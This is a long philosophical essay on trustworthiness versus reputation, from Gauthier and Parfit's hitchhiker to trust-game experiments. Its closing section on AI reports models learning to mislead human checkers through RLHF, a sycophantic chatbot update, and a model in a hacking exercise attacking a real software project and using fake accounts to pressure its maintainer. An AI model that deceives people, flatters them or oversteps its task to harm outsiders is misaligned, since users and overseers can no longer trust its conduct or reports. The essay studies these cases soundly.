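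Even where the condition holds, it doesn't give people a reason to be trustworthy towards everyone. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed computer programs that could examine each other before choosing whether to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program resembling Gauthier's conditional cooperator did well against a wide variety of others. But a second program did equally well against most of them and better against programs that cooperated unconditionally, because it didn't cooperate in return. Someone who is trustworthy only for the benefits has the same reason to cheat a grandmother who would have trusted him whatever he was like.

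### Emotions that show

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank offered an explanation of how people come to be translucent. He argued that emotions commit people to acting in ways they would reject on cold calculation. In Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt can stop someone from cheating when he would gain by it, and anger can make him punish a cheat when he would be better off letting it go.

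Emotions also show in people's faces, posture, breathing and sweat. In Frank's model, an honest person does not cheat a partner even when nobody could punish her (Koliofotis (2021), *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, examines the model in detail). Honest and dishonest people differ in these outward signs, but not clearly enough for anyone to be sure who is honest. Honest people can therefore find each other more often than they would by chance, which gives them the gap between *p* and *q* that Gauthier's argument needs. *Emotions as strategic signals* treats Frank's theory as a version of Gauthier's for this reason, and argues that it inherits the same problems.

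Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where cheating would earn them more. A player considering a switch from cooperating to cheating may believe that the other player will sense his guilt. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, with Gauthier's payoffs of 2/3 for mutual cooperation and 1/3 for mutual cheating. If the other player has a chance *a* of sensing the switch and cheating too, the average payoff from switching is 1 − 2*a*/3, which is less than 2/3 when *a* is more than one half. This example assumes that the other player can sense the switch before choosing, so it doesn't cover someone who decides to steal when he is alone with the money.

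### The perfect imitator

Someone who looked honest but cheated would do better than either of Gauthier's types. In the example with *p* at 0.8 and a population split equally between the two types, opportunists who passed for cooperators as often as real cooperators did would get an average payoff of 0.60, while the cooperators' average would fall to 0.33. Perfect imitation makes *q* equal to *p*, so the condition fails whatever the payoffs are.

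Biologists know this as the problem of the false beard. Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Mutants with the beard but without the helpfulness would receive help without giving any, so they would spread until the helpers died out. Koliofotis explains that Frank's model avoids this problem only by leaving out the equivalent of these mutants, dishonest people who look honest. The model includes only honest people who look honest and dishonest people who don't.

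Koliofotis defends Frank by arguing that the same emotion makes a person look trustworthy and behave well. If a man blushes because he feels guilty, and guilt also keeps him honest, a mutation that removed the guilt would also remove the blush. Koliofotis calls a signal linked to behaviour in this way a red beard, as opposed to a green beard, which merely happens to accompany good behaviour.

The reply works against a mutant who has lost the emotion, but less well against one who still feels it but no longer acts on it. A man can feel guilty, look guilty, and take the money anyway. The red beard is safe from imitators only if nothing can weaken the link between the feeling and the behaviour without also weakening the link between the feeling and the facial expression. Whether any human emotion meets this condition is an empirical question, and Koliofotis acknowledges that researchers haven't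 yet shown which emotions go with particular signs and behaviour.

A more practical reply is that hardly anyone can imitate trustworthiness perfectly. Keeping up a false character in front of a spouse or colleague for twenty years takes skill and constant attention, and most people would find it easier to be honest. That gives them a reason to be trustworthy, but it can't persuade Glaucon's unjust man, who by definition never gets found out.

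### Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem

Suppose someone accepts all this and becomes trustworthy because it benefits him. He still has to keep his word later, when he already has what he wanted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward once they reach his home. But he never does anything he expects to be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. She sees that he won't pay once he is safe, so she leaves him there. Decision theorists now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

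The man would have done better if he were someone who pays. How accurately the driver must read him for this to be true depends on how much the rescue is worth relative to the reward. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, the reward is $1,000, and she reads people correctly with probability *a*. A man who would pay gets an average of *a* × $999,000, and one who wouldn't gets (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. Being someone who pays is better if she is right more than about 50.03% of the time. If the rescue were worth only $2,000, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

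*Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, by the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch, connects cases like this to Newcomb's problem. In Critch's version, a predictor scans your brain and fills two boxes the day before you choose to take either box A alone or both. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if he predicted you would take only A, and nothing if he predicted you would take both. Whatever A contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking A alone. Yet people who take only A leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both leave with $1,000.

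In a second version, the boxes are made of glass. You can see the million, but you must still leave the thousand behind, because otherwise the predictor wouldn't have put the million there. The hitchhiker faces much the same choice when he gets home. He has already been rescued, just as you can already see the million, and he would like to keep the reward money, which corresponds to the thousand. Even if the predictor reads you correctly only 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, being someone who leaves the thousand is still worth about $100,000.

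Critch thinks people are in a weaker form of this situation whenever someone gets to know them and then gives them an opportunity they could abuse. They have a stronger reason to be loyal when the opportunity is more valuable and when the other person understood them better.

Critch's rule in *Deserving Trust, II* is that deserving someone's trust means doing now what she would have wanted you to do when she was deciding whether to trust you, even if she can no longer observe or punish you. When he is tempted to do something, he asks himself whether the person would have trusted him if she had imagined him doing it. He insists that this isn't about reputation, and he is disappointed when colleagues take it to be about how others perceive them. For example, a scientist who wins a grant by promising to publish all her results should publish the embarrassing ones too, even if the funder has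 closed down.

### When the benefit is already in hand

The obvious objection is that the hitchhiker is already home, so paying can't cause the driver to have rescued him, just as leaving the thousand dollars can't put a million in the box. Giving up money now because of a decision somebody made yesterday looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

Critch replies that the hitchhiker is wrong to be so sure where he is. If the driver could predict his choice, something in her mind went through the reasoning he is going through now. The part of him that decides can't tell whether it is deciding in the house or in her imagination, where the rescue still depends on the answer. Even if he is conscious and her imaginary version of him isn't, an accurate prediction means both make the same choice, so his choice can't depend on whether he is conscious.

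This argument works well for a predictor who can copy someone's reasoning, but few lenders or drivers can do that. A woman who lends a friend money usually judges him by his past conduct and manner, and he could have given her the same impression while intending to default. He may also have become greedier since. The argument applies only to the extent that her judgement reflected whatever now decides whether he repays. Critch allows for this by letting the reason to repay be stronger or weaker, and when the opportunity was large, even a little insight on her part may give him enough reason.

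Many philosophers accept that payers do better but deny that paying is rational. They think it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In Parfit's example, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily very irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

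The dispute matters less to someone who is choosing what kind of person to become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when he could gain by ignoring it, and notes that this is less of a problem if a strategy is a fixed program rather than an intention. People aren't programs, but their habits and feelings can partly fix in advance what they will do. At school, Critch spent a long time vividly imagining himself in cases like Newcomb's, until the temptation to take both boxes went away. A hitchhiker who would be ashamed not to pay will pay when he gets home, without first settling whether it is rational.

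### Trustworthiness for its own sake

All these arguments appeal to the trustee's own interests, which makes them an odd explanation of what is wrong with cheating. Suppose a woman lends her savings to a friend and he keeps them. On Gauthier's account, his mistake was having a disposition that makes people less willing to deal with him. Most people would say he was wrong to keep the money because doing so harmed her. Her loss is the same whether or not anybody finds out who caused it, so this reason still applies when nobody is watching him.

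Gold (2014), in *Trustworthiness and Motivations*, distinguishes two kinds of trustworthiness by motive. Weak trustworthiness can come from any motive, including fear of punishment. Strong trustworthiness requires a motive that isn't purely self-regarding, such as concern for the other person or a wish to keep commitments for their own sake. Gold's example is a taxi passenger who pays her fare. The driver will probably never see her again and would have trouble finding her, but most passengers don't think of running off without paying.

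The desire for other people's esteem gives people a reason to seem generous or trustworthy, but a reason to be so only when others will notice. Gold also counts this desire as a strong motive, because it depends on what other people think, but it should not count as strong in answering Glaucon's question. Gold describes a scene from George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss* in which Maggie Tulliver urges her brother to take the better half of a jam puff, mainly so that he will be pleased with her. If he could never learn who had left it for him, that motive would give her no reason to leave it.

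The difference matters in practice where nobody can check. Gold argues that some financial products are so complicated that only the seller can assess them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some bankers knowingly sold products unfit for their purpose, including retirement savings products likely to lose everything within thirteen years. Regulators can ban the worst products, but sellers find ways around the rules. Customers therefore need sellers who wouldn't cheat them even if they could get away with it. Trustworthy sellers also save money, since a contract between people who trust each other doesn't have to cover every possibility. These are good reasons for customers and employers to look for trustworthy bankers, but they don't give a dishonest banker a reason to change.

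Critch's own motives went beyond the benefits of being trusted. In *Deserving Trust, II*, he recalls building a small stack of rocks on a beach for a woman he loved. He wanted it to stay standing because he knew she would have liked it, although he never expected her to see it. Someone who cares about another person this way has a reason to keep a promise to her without any argument from Newcomb's problem.

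Glaucon's unjust man cares only about himself and can fool everyone. The benefits of being trusted can't persuade him to be trustworthy, because he already has them. Philosophers disagree about whether he is making a mistake. Some think he has a reason to keep his word whether or not he cares about it. Others think a person's reasons depend on what he cares about, so the unjust man may be reasoning well even though he treats everyone around him terribly.

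## Whether the two can be fully separated

Glaucon's unjust man, who cheats everyone and has the best name in the city, is possible only if trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness are two different things. The argument that they are has three premises:

1. What an agent does when nobody is watching depends on facts about the agent.
2. What other people believe about the agent depends on the cues they have and on their social setting.
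3. Either of these can change while the other stays the same.

William Thompson is an example of the last premise, since his victim came to think much less of him even though his character hadn't changed. The reverse happens when a clerk becomes greedy the day he gets the keys to the safe, but his employer still thinks well of him.

The premise about unobserved conduct needs a small correction, because conduct depends on the situation as well as the agent. Schlicker and colleagues mention a virus-detection program that becomes less accurate when a virus mutates, although nobody has changed the code. The program was always good at detecting the old strain and bad at detecting the new one, but before the mutation only the old strain was around. So the premise should be that unobserved conduct depends on the agent and the circumstances, but not on what anybody thinks of the agent. Most of the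 objections are to that last part.

### Relative to a person's standards

One objection to fully separating the two starts from Schlicker and colleagues' view that a system's actual trustworthiness is relative to the trustor's standards. Suppose two patients, one light-skinned and one dark-skinned, both require at least 90% accuracy from the skin-cancer classifier, which is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. The classifier is trustworthy for the light-skinned patient but not for the dark-skinned one, even though they use the same program and have the same standard.

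That makes trustworthiness relative to a person, but not dependent on what she believes. If the dark-skinned patient has seen only the 95% figure, she will wrongly think the classifier meets her standard. Schlicker and colleagues keep actual and perceived trustworthiness apart for this reason. They compare a trustor's standards to a checklist, which she fills in as best she can but may get wrong.

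It also does not matter that, on their account, a system becomes more trustworthy when a user lowers her standards, because the system itself has not changed. A boy can likewise become shorter than his sister just because she has grown. The classifier still gets one melanoma in five wrong on dark skin, whatever error rate a patient accepts.

Trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness would be harder to separate if the standard someone is judged by included other people's opinions. For example, a company may want an auditor whom investors will believe, so it needs one with a good reputation. But that reputation is a qualification for the job, like a licence, and an auditor who has it but signs false accounts is still untrustworthy.

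### Rich trustworthiness

Karen Jones thinks people usually want more from each other than a hidden disposition. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she defines basic trustworthiness towards a particular person in a particular area of life. It requires that you are competent in that area and ready to treat the fact that the person is counting on you as a compelling reason to act. Someone can have it even if no one ever relies on them, for instance because prejudice has scared people off.

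A richly trustworthy person also reliably signals what others can and can't count on her for. She has to know the limits of her own competence so that she neither promises too much nor hides what she could do. She also has to understand what others will take as a signal. Saying "trust me" rarely works, so she mostly has to signal through her actions.

This could make being recognised as trustworthy part of being trustworthy, depending on what counts as signalling well. If the audience has to believe the signal, Tom Robinson isn't richly trustworthy, because the jurors are prejudiced, but he could become so by standing trial in a fairer town. It would be strange for a quality of his to depend on where he is tried. If signalling well instead means signalling in a way that a fair-minded audience would understand, Robinson can be richly trustworthy even though the jurors disbelieve him. This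 reading also fits better with Jones's view that trustworthy people who go unrecognised are only sometimes to blame.

On either reading, signalling is an addition to the disposition, and people can have one without the other. A conscientious but very shy colleague may have the disposition and hardly signal it. Conversely, in Jones's example, a spy who infiltrates the command of a genocidal enemy may cultivate a reputation for honesty there so that the enemy will believe his lies. Since Jones denies that even rich trustworthiness is a virtue, signalling is better called a second skill than a second virtue.

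Trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness overlap somewhat. If a woman knows that people are counting on her for something she can't do and says nothing, she is arguably breaking a rule that everyone knows. Misleading people in this way makes her less trustworthy, whereas being modest about a real strength usually doesn't.

Jones also argues that trust and trustworthiness are paired concepts, because trust is the fitting response to trustworthy people, as fear is to dangerous things. If so, perhaps nobody can fully explain one concept without the other. But a person can be trustworthy even when others don't trust them, just as a loose cliff is dangerous even when the walkers below it feel safe.

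### Trust that fulfils itself

Other people's opinions can also change how the trustee behaves, so trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness may not vary as independently as the argument assumes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that visibly relying on someone shows that you think well of them, and that most people want to keep a good opinion once they have it. Victoria McGeer puts more emphasis on hope. Parents who lend a teenager the car help him see himself as a responsible person, and he may become one. In joint work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and McGeer hold that the trustor's obvious reliance gives the trustee a reason to do what she is counting on him to do.

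These mechanisms can have different results. A teenager who only wants his parents' good opinion has no reason to drive carefully when they will never find out, but one who has come to see himself as responsible still has one. In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, Alfano writes that trust can lead people to become trustworthy "or at least simulate" it. Simulation improves their conduct without making them more trustworthy.

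In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007) tested whether people honour trust more often when they believe that someone expects them to. In their simplified trust game, each player gained £3 if the trustor trusted and the trustee honoured that trust. If the trustee broke it, he gained £4.50 and the trustor lost £3.

Each trustor first estimated how likely her partner was to honor her trust. Each trustee then saw the average of the other trustors' estimates and guessed his own partner's. He then chose whether to honor her trust, without knowing whether she had trusted him. Forty trustees made four decisions each and honored trust in 40% of them.

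The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if the trustor didn't trust. The last two columns of the table are estimates from a statistical model.

| Version | If she doesn't trust him | Trustees who came through | If he thinks she is sure he won't | If he thinks she is sure he will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | She gets nothing, he gets £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | Neither gets anything | 40% | 21% | 70% |
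| Needy | She loses £1.50, he gets nothing | 52% | 21% | 92% |

About a fifth of trustees would honour the trust placed in them even if they thought nobody expected it. Beyond that, expectations mattered only when the trustor's decision to trust benefited the trustee or when she needed his help. In the gratuitous version, the trustee would have received his £3 even if she had not trusted him.

The trustees' guesses may partly reflect their own plans, since someone who intends to come through may assume that his partner expects it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would have produced the same pattern in all three versions, but the patterns differed. Their point is fair, but the evidence is indirect. In *Testing guilt aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) used a more direct method, telling participants what their partners expected. In three experiments, two of them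 trust games, the correlation between expectations and generosity was close to zero.

*Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) found that people did behave less trustworthily when they saw that their partners expected little. These results could both be right if people react differently. Some may hate to disappoint a partner who expects a lot, while others may return less to her because her trust looks more like an investment than a kindness. In a mixed group the two reactions could cancel out. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and probably varies from person to person.

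Even if being trusted had a large effect on trustworthiness, the two would still be distinct, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. If parents' trust makes a teenager responsible, they trusted him before he was responsible. The argument for separation requires only that people's opinion of someone can differ from that person's actual disposition, even if each influences the other.

A person's disposition can also stay the same while his behavior varies with how much he is trusted. On the rule-keeping definition, trustworthiness covers how a person acts in many circumstances, including when somebody is counting on him. A trustee who does what he was trusted to do 70% of the time when his partner is confident, and 21% of the time when she isn't, may have the same disposition in both cases.

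The estimates for the kind version show how far trustors' expectations could be self-fulfilling. Suppose trustees always know what trustors expect, and trustors adjust their expectations to what they last saw. If trustors start out certain that every trustee will prove trustworthy, 70% do. When trustors then expect 70%, about 55% do, and the share keeps falling until it settles at about 39%. If trustors start out expecting no trustee to prove trustworthy, the share rises to the same 39%. In the needy version, it settles at about 85%.

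So trustors' expectations affect how trustees behave, but the outcome also depends on how trustees respond to those expectations. Expectations would fully determine behavior only if trustees honored trust exactly as often as trustors expected, whatever that rate was. Every expectation would then be correct, and trustors would have nothing to learn about how trustworthy trustees are.

### Living up to a face

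Other people's expectations could have a larger effect over a lifetime than in a single game. Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, suggest that people get used to being trusted or distrusted because of how their faces look, and come to act accordingly.

Researchers photographed 95 MBA students with neutral expressions and had online judges rate how trustworthy each one looked. Two days later, the students played ten rounds of a card game, with a different partner in each round. In every round, a student secretly drew a high or low card, chose whether to tell the truth about it, and spent two or three minutes trying to persuade the partner. The student earned 10 points if the partner believed a truth and 20 if the partner believed a lie, but a partner who believed a lie lost 20.

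The results cover the 90 students who predicted beforehand how the game would go. They told the truth 62% of the time. The correlation between looking trustworthy and telling the truth was 0.22. For each extra point on the seven-point rating scale, students told the truth about 12 percentage points more often, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 24 points. Students who looked more trustworthy had predicted that their partners would trust them more often. Those who predicted more trust also planned to be more honest, and mostly carried out their plans.

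This is only weak evidence for Slepian and Ames's account, though it fits. The path from face to expected trust to plans to conduct accounts for only about 3.6 of the 12 percentage points. Causation could also run the other way, since a student who already plans to tell the truth has some reason to expect people to believe her. Slepian and Ames accept that a better test would change people's expectations and measure whether their honesty changed too. The studies in Zurich and France also did not find the relationship between faces and conduct that this account tries to explain.

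If the account is right, people have slowly made a false belief about faces true by acting on it. The account still requires the distinction between trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness, because people must have trusted the honest-looking child before her character gave them any reason to. A face would also be an unusual cue, informative only because people treat it as informative.

### Who makes the rules

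A more radical objection is that societies invent the rules, such as promises, job descriptions and traffic laws, and decide whom they bind. On Katherine Hawley's account, a role can give someone a commitment they never wanted. If other people both make the rule and decide whether someone has kept it, trustworthiness may start to look like another kind of reputation.

Making a rule is different from determining who will keep it. Suppose a bakery owner lets staff take unsold bread home, then forbids it starting Monday. The owner's decision makes taking the bread theft, but whether an assistant would take a loaf when the shop is empty depends on the assistant.

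Being officially judged to have kept a rule is also different from having kept it. If a court acquits an embezzler, the law treats him as innocent, but he still took the money. Some rules do make one person's opinion decisive. If a portrait painter promises to satisfy his sitter, her sincere opinion of the picture settles whether he has kept his promise. But it does not settle whether he is trustworthy, and she could be wrong to think that he would take as much care over a sitter with worse eyesight.

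The objection is stronger where a rule leaves room for discretion. Shemmer complains that every existing theory gives too little detail about what trustworthiness requires in such cases. Jones accepts that it is often vague whether someone gave another person's reliance enough weight, and she expects people to disagree about it. For the friend who agreed to mind a baby for two hours and then had a train to catch, there may be no fact about whether leaving would break his promise until the people involved have argued it out. Their judgements then help determine how trustworthy he was. But these judgements are about what he had promised, and people can agree on that and still be wrong about whether he would do it.

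Even on the view that keeping a rule simply *is* doing what the community would accept as keeping it, trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness can differ, because communities judge on partial evidence. A town that admires a cashier who steals whenever the camera is off would think differently if it knew what he did. His reputation is what the town thinks now, while the truth about him, on that view, is what it would think if it knew everything.

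Trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness are distinct but not completely independent. Other people decide which rules apply to someone and how strictly to hold him to them, and the way they treat him may change what he is like. But once the rule and the circumstances are fixed, their belief that he would keep the rule doesn't make him keep it unless the belief affects what he does.

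## Judging whether an AI system is trustworthy

An AI model's trustworthiness is hard to judge, even though researchers can put the model in exactly the same situation hundreds of times and count what it does, which is impossible with a person. Most users go by how its answers read, and experts rely on tests that recent models often recognise as tests.

### What the disposition is

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Given any text, these numbers determine the probability of each possible next word or part of a word, and the model writes by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. The numbers therefore also determine how likely the model is to do something in any given conversation, even one it will never have. The rule-keeping definition uses probabilities of this kind, and a tester can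 estimate any one of them by running the model in the same circumstance many times.

Suppose a model follows a rule in all 300 runs of a test. If it broke the rule 1% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of passing every run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%. Over a million similar tasks, that could mean nearly 10,000 failures. The test also provides little evidence about how the model behaves in different circumstances, and there are far more possible conversations than anyone could sample.

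People rarely use a model on its own, because companies add instructions, tools and filters that block dangerous requests. A filter stops a disposition from showing without removing it, just as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Customers mostly care about how the model behaves with its filters on, but anyone who wants to know what will happen when filters fail has to study the model without them.

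### Trust or mere reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. The main philosophical accounts of trust require the trusted party to have feelings or be someone others can hold responsible, and Ryan thinks AI meets neither condition. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

Simion and Kelp reply that such accounts rely too heavily on human psychology. It makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and learning that it has no goodwill wouldn't settle the question. On their view, a system's obligations come from its function, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet them.

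A function can come from what the designer intended or from a history of being useful. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, which is part of why hearts still exist. Suppose a cancer detector does everything its maker designed it to do but can't recognise the simplest tumours. Cancer detectors exist today partly because they find tumours, and Simion and Kelp hold that the norms from this history override the design when the two conflict. The detector is therefore untrustworthy, and a developer can't make a system trustworthy by designing it to do very little.

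The account also explains why the requirements differ between systems. A credit-scoring system should be able to explain its decisions, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not need to provide patients with the same explanation if few of them could understand it.

A general chatbot's function is harder to identify, because the same chatbot writes poems, gives medical advice and edits computer code. Companies keep making chatbots partly because users like them, and many users like flattery. If whatever keeps a product in use determines its function, a chatbot that flatters users is working properly. Simion and Kelp could answer that the history that gives a chatbot its function has to include a benefit to users, and that flattery pleases people without benefiting them. That seems right, but we can't tell from the history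 alone what counts as a benefit.

Ryan's objection is mainly about the word "trust". He could accept that a system is more or less disposed to follow a rule, and that its users may misjudge how disposed it is. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people who trust an AI system trust it to keep a particular "contract", which should be explicit. They imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than chance. If its users learn which kinds of question it usually gets right, they can rely on it for those.

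### The published rules

Several companies have published rules for their models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

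Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why. The version published in January 2026 generally puts safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. It also says Claude should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it, which is close to a definition of trustworthiness.

Microsoft drafted a code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so it would be unfair to judge its existing models by these rules. The company planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

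In the sense that matters here, a model knows a rule if the rule was part of its training or is in its instructions, and if it can apply the rule correctly when asked. A model does not have to be conscious to know a rule in this sense.

Specific rules are easier to check than broad values. To test whether a model will fail at a task rather than break the rules, a researcher can give it a task it can't finish honestly. "Care" is much vaguer, and two fair-minded people could disagree about whether an answer showed it. OpenAI's shift towards judgement may well produce better conduct in unusual situations, but it will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has done what it should.

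### What misleads users

Few users read these documents or run tests. They judge a chatbot largely by its manner, using habits they learned from dealing with people. Someone who writes fluently and confidently about kidney disease has usually studied it, but a language model writes fluently about almost everything, so its fluency is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely,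 and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An AI system that admits doubt can help people judge when to rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A human-like manner can therefore be useful when it conveys real uncertainty, but hedging every answer would not help people tell which ones to doubt.

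In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 participants to judge replies to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and a language model wrote the others, which physicians graded as high or low in accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the two sources apart. They trusted even the low-accuracy AI replies about as much as the doctors' replies, and many said they would follow the advice. They also trusted accurate AI replies more when told that a doctor had written them.

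A company's name may work like the doctor's label. In the survey of code reviewers described earlier, about a third said that a tool's reputation affected their initial trust in its code. A brand carries some information, since a company's models often share training methods. But companies release new models every few months, and two models from the same company can behave very differently. In the hacking tests described below, one Anthropic model tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and another never did.

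### Training on human approval

Training can widen the gap between how good an answer seems and how good it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. This improves the model only as far as the raters can recognise good answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's computer programs or its answers to questions about long passages. After training on human approval, the model was better at convincing the checkers but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that checkers accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

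Raters rewarded some wrong answers that happened to look right, and training made such answers more common, although nobody had trained the model to deceive. In terms of the lens model, training improved the cues directly, which made them less informative. The checkers had little time, so the finding applies to people who check quickly, as many users do.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

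A much larger study found a similar trade-off in political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. Models also still flatter users. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that a model's tendency to agree with users depends on how they phrase their messages.

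### Why tests can mislead experts

Experts can test a model on thousands of cases, but a good score is weak evidence if the model was trained on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) showed this with older Claude models and a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits. Someone who saw only the test score would have thought the model had become more trustworthy.

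Other training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, which is a different task from facing one, and the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. One plausible explanation is that reasons apply to more situations than examples do.

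Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over further than others, but they didn't find that any carries over everywhere, so the two findings are compatible. Models seem to have something like the local traits that Doris attributes to people, so an expert who finds a model honest in one setting can't assume it will be honest in another.

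Trustworthiness also differs from safety. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and more freedom. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as great.

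### The attack on a real software project

Before releasing a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the overall alignment risk was low. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

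In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

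Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the attack would be weaker evidence about its disposition. When the Institute first disclosed the incident in August, its researchers didn't yet know at what point the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

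Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They recreated the situation in a simulator without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, models work from written summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the model's summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

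With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 statements added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The direct instruction therefore stopped most of the attacks that 16 statements of fact hadn't stopped. Mythos 5 seems to have been fairly disposed to obey an explicit prohibition, though a 12% failure rate is alarming for such a rule. It was hardly disposed to apply a general rule against harming outsiders when that interfered with the task. It applied the general rule correctly when asked, so ignorance doesn't explain the failure. Levine and colleagues found a similar gap in people, who rated their own reliability very highly and then often kept the money.

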